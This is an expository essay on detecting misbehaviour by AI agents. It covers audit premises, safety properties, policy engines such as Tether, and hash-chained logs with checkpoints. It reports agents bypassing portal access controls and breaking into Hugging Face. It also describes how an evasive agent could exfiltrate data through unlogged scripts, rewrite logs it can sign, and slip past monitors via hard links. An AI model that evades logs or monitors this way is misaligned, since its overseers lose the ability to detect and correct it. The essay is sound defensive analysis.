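# Detecting Misbehaviour by AI Agents with Tamper-Evident Logs and Policy Constraints

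## The claim, its terms and its five premises

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies let them read files, query databases, send messages and make payments. Because nobody watches most of these steps, security guidance recommends keeping a tamper-evident log of them, in which a checker can detect any later change. It also recommends policy constraints, which are rules on the agent's actions that software checks before or after the agent acts. These measures are meant to reveal misbehaviour whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or intended harm.

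*Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) combines both safeguards in one design. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no official standing as a standard. It specifies a format for signed receipts, a way to link them, and a gate that checks an action against the agent's rules before the action runs. A third party should then be able to verify that the agent kept to its declared rules, that the check came before the action, and that nobody has tampered with the log since.

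Two incidents made the matter urgent in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports both cases and says the agency Services Australia was not notified until 10 September, twelve weeks after the agent opened the files. It concludes that organisations need evidence as well as policies.

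### An agent that sends email

The terms are easiest to fix on an ordinary case. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm whose agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails some of them to people outside. The firm states that a person approves every external email. (Zhao made up the records for teaching; no real agent sent anything.)

The model in such an agent only produces text. The software that runs it, called the harness, gives it the task and a list of tools. When the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send email" with a recipient and an attachment filled in, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model uses that result to produce its next call, and the loop continues until the task is done. The harness usually writes the log as well.

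The firm is the operator, which means it deploys the agent and is responsible for it. The agent's principals are the people or organisations it acts for, here the firm and the employee who set the task. The record, also called the log or trace, is the stored account of what the agent did. An entry in Zhao's example contains the version of the agent, the user, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time.

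An audit trail is a record that the operator keeps so that someone who was not present can check what happened. Many logs do not meet this standard. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, Velida, a developer, describes securing his own health-data assistant and concedes that administrators can modify both its application logs and its stored conversations.

Zhao's firm backs its public statement with a written rule. Every external email with an attachment must be covered by a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. An authorisation server stores the permissions, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's own log contains a confirmation from the chat window but refers to no permission. The server's log contains no permission that covers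 the email, so if that log is complete for the period, the agent broke the rule. Misbehaviour is any action that breaks a stated rule of the agent's principals, whatever caused it.

### What makes an agent rogue

A rogue agent works toward something its principals have forbidden or would refuse, whether or not an attacker planted the aim. An agent that picks the wrong recipient by mistake misbehaves but is not rogue. An agent can also be rogue without misbehaving, as defined above, if it works against the firm while keeping to every written rule, which is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on rules.

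Security guidance uses the word somewhat differently. OWASP (2025), an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, drew up its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 with more than 100 experts, and "Rogue Agents" is the tenth entry (ASI10). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), sums up the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Snyk's training lesson, *Rogue agents*, describes malicious or compromised agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully or deceptively. The lesson focuses on what happens after the deviation begins. The OWASP list covers the intrusion that set it off in a separate entry, Agent Goal Hijack.

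The security entry is about whether the agent has left its function or scope, and the definition by principals is about whom it serves. For the firm's email agent, the two would nearly always give the same result. They differ when a criminal runs the agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures indexed by the OWASP categories, counts "adversary-operated agent use" under ASI10, but an agent that does what the criminal wants is loyal to its principal, however much it harms others. The distinction matters because the whole scheme of logs and rules presumes an operator who would like to know what the agent did, and a criminal has no reason to keep honest logs for the police.

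*Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, defines rogue actions as tool calls that diverge from the user's intent, with or without an adversary. In one of its examples, a browsing agent that nobody had hijacked met a "not found" result, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. This definition is easier to check against a log than one based on allegiance, because a log records an agent's actions but not its allegiance.

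The word "rogue" fits some incidents but not all. A critic quoted by Scientific American objects that it hides the human decisions behind an incident. In the critic's account, people built agents to find software exploits, put them in flawed or permissive environments, and got hacking. The objection has some force when the principals asked for a break-in, because the agent was then not acting against them and the blame lies with the request. But Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports an autonomous hack in Australia that began when a man asked his assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, not to hack anything.

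### The argument

The hope that logs and rules will expose misbehaviour of every kind rests on five premises:

1. The misbehaviour breaks a rule that someone can check from the agent's actions.
2. Nobody can change an entry in the record unnoticed.
3. The record contains a truthful entry for every relevant action.
4. The records suffice to decide whether the agent broke the rule.
5. Someone checks them in time.

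Therefore misbehaviour is detectable whatever the agent intended.

The conclusion follows if all five premises hold. If one fails, the operator can't rely on detecting misbehaviour, but may still learn of it by luck, for example if the recipient of a misdirected email complains.

The firm's email rule fits the first premise well because software can compare the recipient, attachment and prior approval. A rule such as "disclose no identifying information" fits it poorly because someone has to read the text and judge it, and Zhao lists such rules as out of reach for this kind of check. Harm can also build up from steps that each pass the check. In Snyk's lesson, a fictional search-indexing agent drifts after reading a misleading document. It pulls in files it was never supposed to index, then ranks security advisories so low that staff stop finding them. Its permissions allowed every access,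 and the investigators find no policy violation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit trails, therefore treats the sequence of steps as the unit of harm. A rule about sequences can catch some of this harm, but only if someone has written it in advance.

Cryptography supports the second premise, usually through a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. The premise covers only entries that exist, not an email that was never logged, so completeness needs a separate premise.

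The third premise depends on which actions count as "relevant". *Agent Flight Recorder* counts as an action any tool call, approval decision, delegation request or outside effect such as a file write. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) leaves the choice to whoever sets up the system, and defines exactly what the system must then do. A test *D* picks out the actions that need accounting for. For every action *x* that the agent executes with *D(x)* = 1, the record must contain an entry that binds together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's position in the session. Afterwards no party, including the agent and its operator, may be able to deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the entry and locating it. The paper calls this property agent nonrepudiation. It combines the second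 and third premises, since "for every action" requires completeness and "deny or alter" concerns integrity. Both requirements also appear in the OWASP mitigation that Velida quotes, which calls for "comprehensive, immutable and signed audit logs", and of these qualities comprehensiveness is by far the hardest to achieve.

A complete and unaltered record can still lack the information needed to settle the question, so the fourth premise is sufficiency. If the log has an entry for every email but no field for the recipient, nobody can tell whether the permissions covered the emails, and more entries of the same kind would not help. Zhao therefore allows a claim that every action met the policy to be judged supported, contradicted, or undecidable. One of the invented emails is undecidable because its log entry names no permission and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that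 hour. The permission may never have existed, or the record of it may have been lost with the server's log.

Timing matters because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Snyk's lesson gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when its software ran unintended strategies after a faulty deployment. Every trade was valid and authorised. A flawless review of the records the next morning would have explained the loss but not prevented any of it.

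*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email whose recipient complains the next day, but gives a slightly different list of five. It says a defensible verdict names the action, its context, whether the action complied, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Its requirement that software can check compliance from the record covers the first and fourth premises together, and its integrity requirement matches the second. It splits completeness in two, requiring a record of individual actions and of the phases around them, such as a blocked first attempt and a retry that a person then approved. Without those phases, an auditor cannot tell whether an email was sent without incident or was a second attempt to get round the policy.

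Nian and colleagues also require that the auditor can trace responsibility along the chain from user to agent to tool. The argument above does not need this, because it concludes only that misbehaviour comes to light. However, they treat timeliness as a measure of audit quality rather than a requirement, so a system can count as auditable even if violations take long to surface. That is reasonable for accountability after the fact, but not for an operator who wants to stop an agent, so the fifth premise stays.

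### Two readings of "regardless of intent"

An agent's intent is the outcome it chose an action to bring about, as opposed to outcomes that merely followed. The conclusion that misbehaviour is detectable whatever the agent's intent can mean two quite different things.

On the weak reading, the verdict needs no finding about motive. In the case of the email to the press address, the gateway logged a delivery, the rule required permission, and the server had none. The model may have misread the task, a document in the folder may have contained hidden instructions from an attacker, or the agent may have been pursuing an aim of its own. The verdict is the same in each case, and nobody has to look inside the model to reach it. Zhao says explicitly that the verdict does not settle what the employee who clicked "confirm" understood or intended. It does not settle the agent's intent either.

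On the strong reading, detection works even against an agent that tries to avoid it. This is a much stronger claim, and it is what people worried about rogue agents usually want.

A careless agent might send the wrong document to the wrong person through the ordinary email tool, since it has no reason to use another. The harness executes the call and logs it. Completeness holds for this email, but only because the agent happened to act where the harness was logging. An evasive agent with the same task that can also run code might instead write a short script that uploads the document to an outside website. The harness logs that a script ran, perhaps with an innocent file name, and the email log contains nothing. If the agent can write to the log itself, it can leave out the script entry too. Either way, all the entries that do exist pass verification.

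Completeness has to cover more for an evasive agent than for a careless one. With a careless agent, the log only needs a truthful entry for each forbidden action the agent took. With an evasive agent, the logging must guarantee such an entry for every forbidden action the agent could have taken. An operator who tests the logging on well-meaning agents and finds every email recorded has evidence that it meets the first requirement, but almost no evidence that it meets the second.

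Zhao proves a version of this, treating the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party that may omit actions from its log but never invents any. Suppose that in one history the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it sends the same two and a third without permission, and omits the third from the log. The logs are identical, so a checker who reads only the log must return the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be false for the second history and "contradicted" would be false for the first, so the checker must return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only logged entries and the third email was never logged.

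One authenticated email and a complete list of permissions are enough to show that the agent broke the rule. To show that it never did, the auditor needs records outside the audited party's control that would have exposed any violation. An operator can therefore catch a careless agent with fairly ordinary logs, which is a real achievement under the weak reading. But a month without recorded violations doesn't show that the agent behaved well, because an agent that successfully evaded detection would leave the same logs.

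The natural remedy is a second writer, a component outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. The firm's mail gateway is one. In another of Zhao's invented situations, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The mismatch doesn't show the cause. The agent may have bypassed its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway also covers only mail, so it would not record the script that uploads the document to a website. Against an evasive agent, the operator needs a second writer on every route by which data can leave the firm, including routes nobody has foreseen.

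## Which rules a machine can enforce or check

The first premise is that misbehaviour breaks a rule that someone can check from the agent's actions. Software can examine an action before the agent carries it out and block it if it breaks a rule, which is enforcement, or it can check the log afterwards and report any breach. The argument requires only the log check. Most of the theory is about enforcement, but it also applies to checking logs, with one useful exception.

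### What a monitor can enforce

A reference monitor is a component that checks each attempt a program makes to access files, tools or the network, and allows or blocks it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) developed the approach for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The program must be unable to tamper with the monitor, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

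Anderson complained that the commercial systems of his day had controls only against accidents and errors, because their designers had dismissed the possibility of a deliberate attack. A harness that refuses forbidden tool calls can have the same weakness. It will stop a careless agent that picks the wrong tool, but the evasive agent's upload script bypasses it, so the harness fails the second requirement.

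*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor that meets all three conditions can enforce. The monitors it considers observe a single run of a program, step by step, and can intervene only by halting it. They have no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different input. Schneider proved that every rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, which means that any breach shows at a definite point in the run and nothing later can repair it. In symbols, let σ be a run and σ[..i] its first i steps. If σ breaks the rule, then there is some i such that every run beginning with σ[..i] also breaks it.

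The proof follows from the monitor's limits. The monitor checks one run at a time, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. A run might end before later steps could correct a breach, so the rule must count a run in breach as still in breach however it continues. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

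"No external email without approval" is a safety property, since the breach happens at a specific step, when the unapproved email goes out. "The agent eventually finishes its task" is what computer scientists call a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens eventually. No particular step breaches it, because an agent that hasn't finished might still do so later. Neither a monitor nor an auditor with a perfect log of the run so far can therefore detect a breach. In practice, setting a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, such as "The agent finishes within 24 hours", which an auditor can check from the log once the 24 hours have passed.

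Some deadline rules can also be checked but not enforced. Schneider points out that some safety properties are still unenforceable, because a monitor can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing. Basin (2012) and co-authors account for this in their theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. If an action that the monitor can only observe can cause a breach, the monitor cannot enforce the rule. For example, a firm's rule might give an agent an hour to delete a client's files after the client withdraws consent. The monitor can register that the hour has passed, but halting the agent will not delete the files. An auditor who reads the log afterwards still finds the breach, and the first premise requires only that.

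Rules about information are harder to check. Suppose a rule forbids anything in a client's file from influencing what outsiders can read. The agent reads the file, then posts "the meeting is on Thursday" in a public ticket. Whether it broke the rule depends on what it would have posted if the file had said something else. If it would have written Thursday anyway, nothing leaked. If it picks Thursday for insolvent clients and Friday for the rest, anyone who knows the code has learnt that the client is insolvent. Even a complete, unaltered log of the run would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the agent broke the rule.

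Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call rules of this kind hyperproperties, because they concern a set of possible runs and can't be checked from any single run. Schneider had already noted that ruling out more runs can break an information-flow rule, though it can never break a safety property. For example, if a monitor halts the agent whenever the client file mentions insolvency, an outsider can learn about the insolvency by noticing that the agent has stopped.

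In practice, monitors enforce a stricter safety property that implies the rule on information, such as "no public posts after reading a client file". Software can check this property by examining only the current run, but enforcing it also blocks posts that would have leaked nothing. The agent systems described below all make some version of this trade-off.

### The client-file rule, worked through

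Schneider's first example is a monitor that forbids sending any message after the program has read a file. A firm would probably want something milder: after reading a client file, no external send without approval. An automaton can enforce this. It is always in one of a few states, and each action of the agent either moves it to another state, leaves it where it is, or has no permitted move, in which case the monitor stops the agent. Three states are enough here:

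- *Clean*: the agent has read no client file. Reading one moves the automaton to *holding*. All other actions, including sends, leave it in *clean*.
- *Holding*: the agent has read a client file and has no approval. An approval moves the automaton to *approved*. An external send has no permitted move. Anything else leaves it in *holding*.
- *Approved*: the agent may make one external send, which moves the automaton back to *holding*. Reading another client file also moves it back, because the person gave the approval before the agent had read that file. Anything else leaves it in *approved*.

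Four short runs show how it behaves.

| What the agent does | States of the automaton | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a public file, sends an email | clean → clean → clean | Permitted |
| Reads a client file, sends an email | clean → holding | Stopped before the email |
| Reads a client file, gets approval, sends an email | clean → holding → approved → holding | Permitted |
| Reads a client file, posts a paraphrase of it in a public ticket | clean → holding → holding | Permitted |

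The email can be the same each time, so a check that looks only at the email cannot apply this rule. The automaton applies it by storing only which of three states it is in.

In the last run, the monitor let the client's information leave the firm in a post because the rule covers only sending, and whoever defined "send" was thinking of email. The paraphrase made no difference, since the automaton never looks at the text and would have stopped the same paraphrase in an email. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and that the definition has to include every one.

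Adding public tickets to the definition closes this gap, but it also stops the agent from posting "printer fixed" in a ticket after reading a client file. Other gaps may remain, such as an entry in a shared calendar or the name of a file in a folder that a supplier can open.

The automaton also misses leaks that span sessions if it starts each session in *clean*. Suppose the agent summarises a client file in notes.txt on Monday. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads notes.txt, which nobody has marked as a client file, and emails it out. To catch this, the engine would have to label the data itself as well as track the session's state.

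An auditor can run the same automaton over a log and get the same verdicts if the log lists the reads, approvals and sends in order.

### From single calls to whole paths

The software that applies such rules to agents is usually called a policy engine. The simplest engines check each tool call on its own against a list of permissions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) puts the research systems Progent and AgentSpec in this group, along with the policy language Cedar. These engines can check whether an agent may send email, or send it to a given address, but they keep no state between calls, so they can't take into account that the agent has just read a client file.

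Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, treat such permissions as a special case of something more general. In their framework a rule is a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ)

Here A is the agent's identity, P the path it has taken so far, s\* the action it proposes, and Σ a state that all the organisation's agents share. The output is a number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control uses only A and the type of s\*, so it can forbid an agent to send any email, but it can't forbid email only after the agent has read a client file. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't block one the agent proposes anyway, so it isn't a rule in this sense.

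Kaptein and colleagues have the engine keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data so far, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path at every step. These values serve much the same purpose as the automaton's state. The engine then lets the action pass, pauses it for a hint or a human decision, or blocks it and ends the task.

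One of their sample rules, similar to the client-file rule, forbids a high-risk agent from taking an external action unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Taken literally, a single approval at the start would permit every later send, including one that follows a client file the approver never knew about. In the automaton above, approvals expire after one send or a new client file. A compliance officer could easily miss this difference, and an agent that asks for approval early would benefit from it even if it did not intend to cheat.

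Rules that span several agents require Σ. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent reads data on a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent may have stayed within its own permissions, and the breach appears only when their two paths are combined. The barrier is still a safety property, because any breach occurs at a definite step in the agents' joint run. A monitor can enforce the barrier if it receives both agents' actions.

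The way they combine rules is less convincing. If n rules give scores π₁ to πₙ for an action, the combined score is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, which holds only if the breaches are independent. Breaches of two rules that both react to an external email are not independent. Many small scores can also produce a large one. Twenty rules that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, so the engine may block an action that no single rule would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues raise this second problem themselves, and they say that the scores in the implementation they describe are severity ratings that nobody has calibrated against real violations.

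Their paper contains no experiments. They expect the checks to take little time compared with the model's own computation, but they haven't measured it. They concede elsewhere that a call an agent can skip provides no verifiable guarantee, and the implementation has agents call the engine before each step. The implementation is a product of Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with.

They also assume that agents don't model the engine to plan paths that stay below its thresholds. They consider this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile. They say their approach catches incidental violations but cannot anticipate strategy, so in the earlier terms it is meant for careless agents. The Australian portal incident three months later makes the assumption harder to rely on, although it doesn't show planning against a monitor.

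### Following the data

Path rules still don't handle notes.txt well. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that Amazon introduced in August 2026, can apply rules to the history of an agent's tool calls, by default up to 24 hours back. Sistla and colleagues try to use it to keep a company's inventory from reaching an outside website. One rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from the inventory. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to a report, a second rule has to describe both copies, and three copies need a third rule. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, the operator needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three kinds of copying and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns, and an agent that copies five times gets past them all.

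A catch-all rule can forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. It catches chains of any length, but it also stops the upload of a status report made from a public template. (Sistla and colleagues are describing a rival product here. They couldn't run it on their own tests, because the sandbox that goes with it does not support arbitrary programs.)

The alternative is to attach a label that stays with the data as it moves. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is one of several systems that carry labels through structured tool calls, where the engine has information in advance about what each tool does with its inputs. Sistla and colleagues object that the engine lacks this information when an agent can use a command line. A command that runs a Python script may read any file and contact any server, and none of this has to appear in the text of the command.

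Tether, their own engine, finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable layer over the file system and tracing its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a server. Meanwhile, a proxy holds outgoing network requests. From the trace, Tether infers a sequence of actions of eleven kinds, such as read, copy and upload. If the rules permit all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. If not, it discards both. The rules therefore apply equally whether the agent copies a file with the usual command or with its own script.

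Each file has a confidentiality label, in the order Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and so does the agent's working memory, whose label is written T. (A separate label records whether the data is trusted.) For the client-file problem, four updates matter:

- When the agent reads a file, T rises to the file's label if that is higher.
- When a command copies a file, the copy takes on the label of the original, and T stays the same.
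- When the agent writes to a file, the file's label rises to T if T is higher.
- When the agent uploads a file, Tether checks the higher of T and the file's label against what the destination may receive.

In the inventory example, the report starts out Public and the agent may upload it. The agent then copies the Sensitive inventory over the report. When the agent issues the same upload command again, Tether refuses it. One rule is enough to block the upload, however many intermediate copies the agent makes. The rule also covers notes.txt, as long as the operator keeps the labels from one session to the next.

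If the client file is Sensitive, reading it raises T to Sensitive. The policy that Sistla and colleagues wrote for their tests lets Sensitive data go only to local machines and listed application services. Tether's rules cover every kind of network send, so if the ticket system is an ordinary outside website, Tether stops the paraphrase from being posted in the public ticket. But if the operator has listed the ticket system as an application service, the post goes through, even if anyone can read the tickets. Tether therefore no longer needs a list of every sending command, but it needs an accurate list of who can read what at each destination.

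That policy never lowers a label, so an agent that has read a Sensitive file cannot send anything to an outside website for the rest of the run, even with approval. The firm with the email agent would have to add a step that lowers the label. Sistla and colleagues left this step out because their tests didn't require it, and they say it would be easy to add.

Tether's rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. The test policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven statements about it that hold for action sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network. The proofs cover only the inferred actions, so they don't rule out Secret data leaving in a way the tracing misses.

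They looked for such gaps by instructing an AI agent to get past the monitor in ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against the first version and in none after two rounds of repairs. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. The final result is encouraging, but Anderson's caution about the "tiger teams" of his time, who tested systems by trying to break into them, applies here too. He wrote that when such a team fails, the security of the system is simply unknown.

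### How well it worked

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two collections of system-administration and programming tasks. In some runs the agent only did its job, and in others it also carried out an attack. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a second AI model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode both with its default instructions and with Tether's rules added to them.

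| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which a reviewer cannot recognise from the command alone. It could also give different verdicts when it checked the same run twice, which makes its decisions harder to reproduce later. But when given Tether's rules, it interfered with harmless work slightly less often than Tether did.

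The perfect score covers only the 344 attacks from runs in which every action was of a kind that Tether can trace and model. Of the other runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay, 28.2 per cent in one collection and 22.1 per cent in the other depended on the content of what the agent wrote, such as malicious changes to code in a file it was allowed to edit. They say that no formal monitor can handle these. Another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block their use but cannot follow data through them, so it is of little help to an operator whose agent needs a database.

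Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose rules, tried them on runs from the benchmarks, and revised them until the policy met their safety conditions without blocking too much harmless work. They do not mention keeping back any runs for the final test, so the 4.7 per cent is probably better than a firm would get on tasks that were not used to shape the rules. The runs were also recordings, so the agents in them could not try another route when blocked. Agents could do that only in the small experiment with ten tasks.

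The tool they used to trace system calls noticeably slowed their experiments. They give no figure but expect a faster tracer to help. They decrypted web traffic only for servers they had simulated, so a real deployment would need additional software to inspect most of what an agent sends.

### Rules nobody thought to write

The public ticket illustrates the general objection that people who write rules in advance can forbid only what they have imagined. An agent that tries many routes to a goal will sooner or later take one they did not imagine.

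The usual reply is to deny by default. The operator lists what the agent may do and the monitor refuses everything else, so it blocks harmful actions even if nobody foresaw them. Cedar and Dogwood work this way. Schneider's theory supports this approach up to a point, since a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces every laxer rule that follows from it. But the strictest rule forbids everything. Kaptein and colleagues note the same problem in their own framework, where an engine that blocks every task has no violations but gets no work done.

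Tether's test policy mostly does the opposite. It permits any action that no rule covers and treats any unlabelled file as Public and trusted, so the agent could read an unlabelled client file and post it anywhere. An operator can change these defaults, and the policy can also restrict network traffic to a list of permitted hosts.

Tether's strictness led it to block 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them the agent edited a protected system file although its task did not specify this, sometimes while installing a package. Seven involved hosts that weren't on the list. In the other 17 the agent ran a command, such as a search through every file on the machine, that opened files marked Secret or Sensitive, and Tether had to treat the agent as having read them. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag the first two kinds and suggest asking the user instead of refusing. The user would then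 have to review these requests. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large number of agents will produce more requests than people can properly review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve whatever comes up.

Most blocks would be false alarms in ordinary use, because attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand is an attack and Tether performs as it did in the tests. In 100,000 runs it would stop all 100 attacks and about 4,650 harmless runs, so only about one block in 47 would be an attack. The operator will then want to add exceptions, and each exception is a new opening for attacks. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that new rules first run in a mode that only flags actions, so the operator can see what they would have blocked. This is sensible but slow. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical policies for SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux, took about five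 years to develop.

Denying by default blocks actions that aren't on the list, but it doesn't prevent harm done through permitted ones. If the agent needs the ticket system for its job, the operator has to permit it, and the agent can then post the paraphrase without breaking a rule. The firm can forbid all posts after the agent reads a client file, as the stricter automaton did, and accept the lost work. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether the text reveals anything about the client. Sistla and colleagues suggest giving that job to a trusted AI classifier, whose output the formal rules can then use. The guarantee then depends on the classifier being right, and an operator who relies on it to detect leaks will miss any that it misses.

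## What a hash chain proves and what it does not

An auditor who runs the client-file automaton over a log gets the right verdict only if the log still contains what the harness wrote. The second premise is that nobody can change an entry unnoticed, which is usually enforced with a hash chain. Much of the chain's protection depends on a small piece of data that someone other than the log's writer has to keep.

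A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that such a function be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find two different inputs x and x′ for which H(x) = H(x′). Such pairs, called collisions, exist because there are more possible inputs than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

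In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to and including its own. To verify a log, a checker recomputes the hashes from the first entry onwards and compares them with the stored ones.

### Five entries and a checkpoint

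Suppose the firm's email agent leaves a log with these entries:

1. The agent receives a task from an employee.
2. It reads a client file.
3. It emails the file to a press address without approval.
4. It saves a summary in a shared folder.
5. It emails the summary to another outside address, also without approval.

After entry 4, the harness sends the number 4 and the hash h₄ to an outside auditor, who keeps them but has no copy of the entries. These two values form a checkpoint, which is a record of the log's length and latest hash stored with a party that the log's writer does not control.

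| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 3 | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits entry 3 and recomputes h₃, h₄ and h₅ | Not detected | Detected |
| Someone cuts off entry 5 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Someone cuts off entries 4 and 5 | Not detected | Detected |
| The harness never writes an entry for an action | Not detected | Not detected |

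If someone replaces the press address in entry 3 with the employee's own address, the entry no longer produces the stored h₃. But H is public and needs no key, so anyone who can write to the log can also recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅ to make the chain consistent again. The only sign of the change is then that the new h₄ differs from the auditor's.

Cutting entries off the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a security layer for AI tools that design genetic sequences, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. A log that has lost its last two entries therefore looks like one that was always shorter. The auditor notices the loss here because the checkpoint requires at least four entries and the log has three. If only entry 5 is removed, the remaining four match the checkpoint, so the auditor does not notice that the record of the second unapproved email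 is missing.

A writer who can recompute the chain is bound only up to the last checkpoint that someone else holds. If that checkpoint is hₙ, the hash after entry n, the writer can still change, drop or replace any later entry. Changing any of the first n entries without changing hₙ would require a hash collision. Suppose two logs produce the same hₙ but differ somewhere in their first n entries. Each log computes hₙ from eₙ and hₙ₋₁. If those inputs differ between the logs, they are a collision. If they are the same, the logs must differ in an earlier entry while sharing hₙ₋₁, so the same argument applies one step back. Since the logs differ somewhere, repeating this must reach a collision by the first entry.

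More frequent checkpoints leave less of the log open to rewriting. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If an agent produces one entry per second and the recorder publishes a checkpoint every 100 entries, an intruder can rewrite roughly the last 100 seconds. With a checkpoint every 1,000 entries, this grows to about 17 minutes. Publishing a checkpoint every 100 entries for a log of 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the prices the paper assumes. An operator can also delay a checkpoint until it has altered the log, so someone has to check that checkpoints arrive on schedule.

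The checkpoint must also be stored where the people it is meant to constrain can't alter it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for securing agent records, points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the append-only log is inside the operator's own systems. The release described in *BioFirewall* has this limit because the same administrators control the log and the verifier. Its chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people with fewer privileges, but not a rewrite by an administrator. That may be enough for a firm that is worried only about its agent, but not for a client who is worried that the firm itself might alter the log.

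### What signatures and changing keys add

Unlike a bare hash, a digital signature on a log entry lets anyone check that the holder of a particular secret key signed it. Someone who can write to the log's storage but doesn't have the key can edit an entry and recompute the hashes, but can't sign the results. They can still delete entries from the end of the log, since this requires no new signature.

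Anyone who holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again. If the harness stores the key on a machine where the agent can run code, an evasive agent may be able to do the same.

Haber and Stornetta faced the same problem with a service that certifies when a document existed. A client sends the document's hash, and the service adds the date and signs both. The signature shows that the certificate came from the service, but a dishonest service could sign a false date. They therefore had the service include data from the previous certificate in each new one, and tell each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which must contain the disputed document's hash, and then continue along the chain. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it into a sequence whose later certificates other clients already hold.

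The clients' certificates work as checkpoints, and nobody has to trust any particular client. Haber and Stornetta note that this protection does not depend on signatures. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of false certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger gives up checking. A firm with a private log has no other clients, so it has to find someone else to hold its checkpoints.

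In their other design, the document's hash determines which k users must sign it, so a forger cannot choose accomplices as signers. If a fraction ε of users is dishonest, the forger has to try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes before one selects only dishonest users. If half the users are dishonest and k is 40, that is about a trillion attempts.

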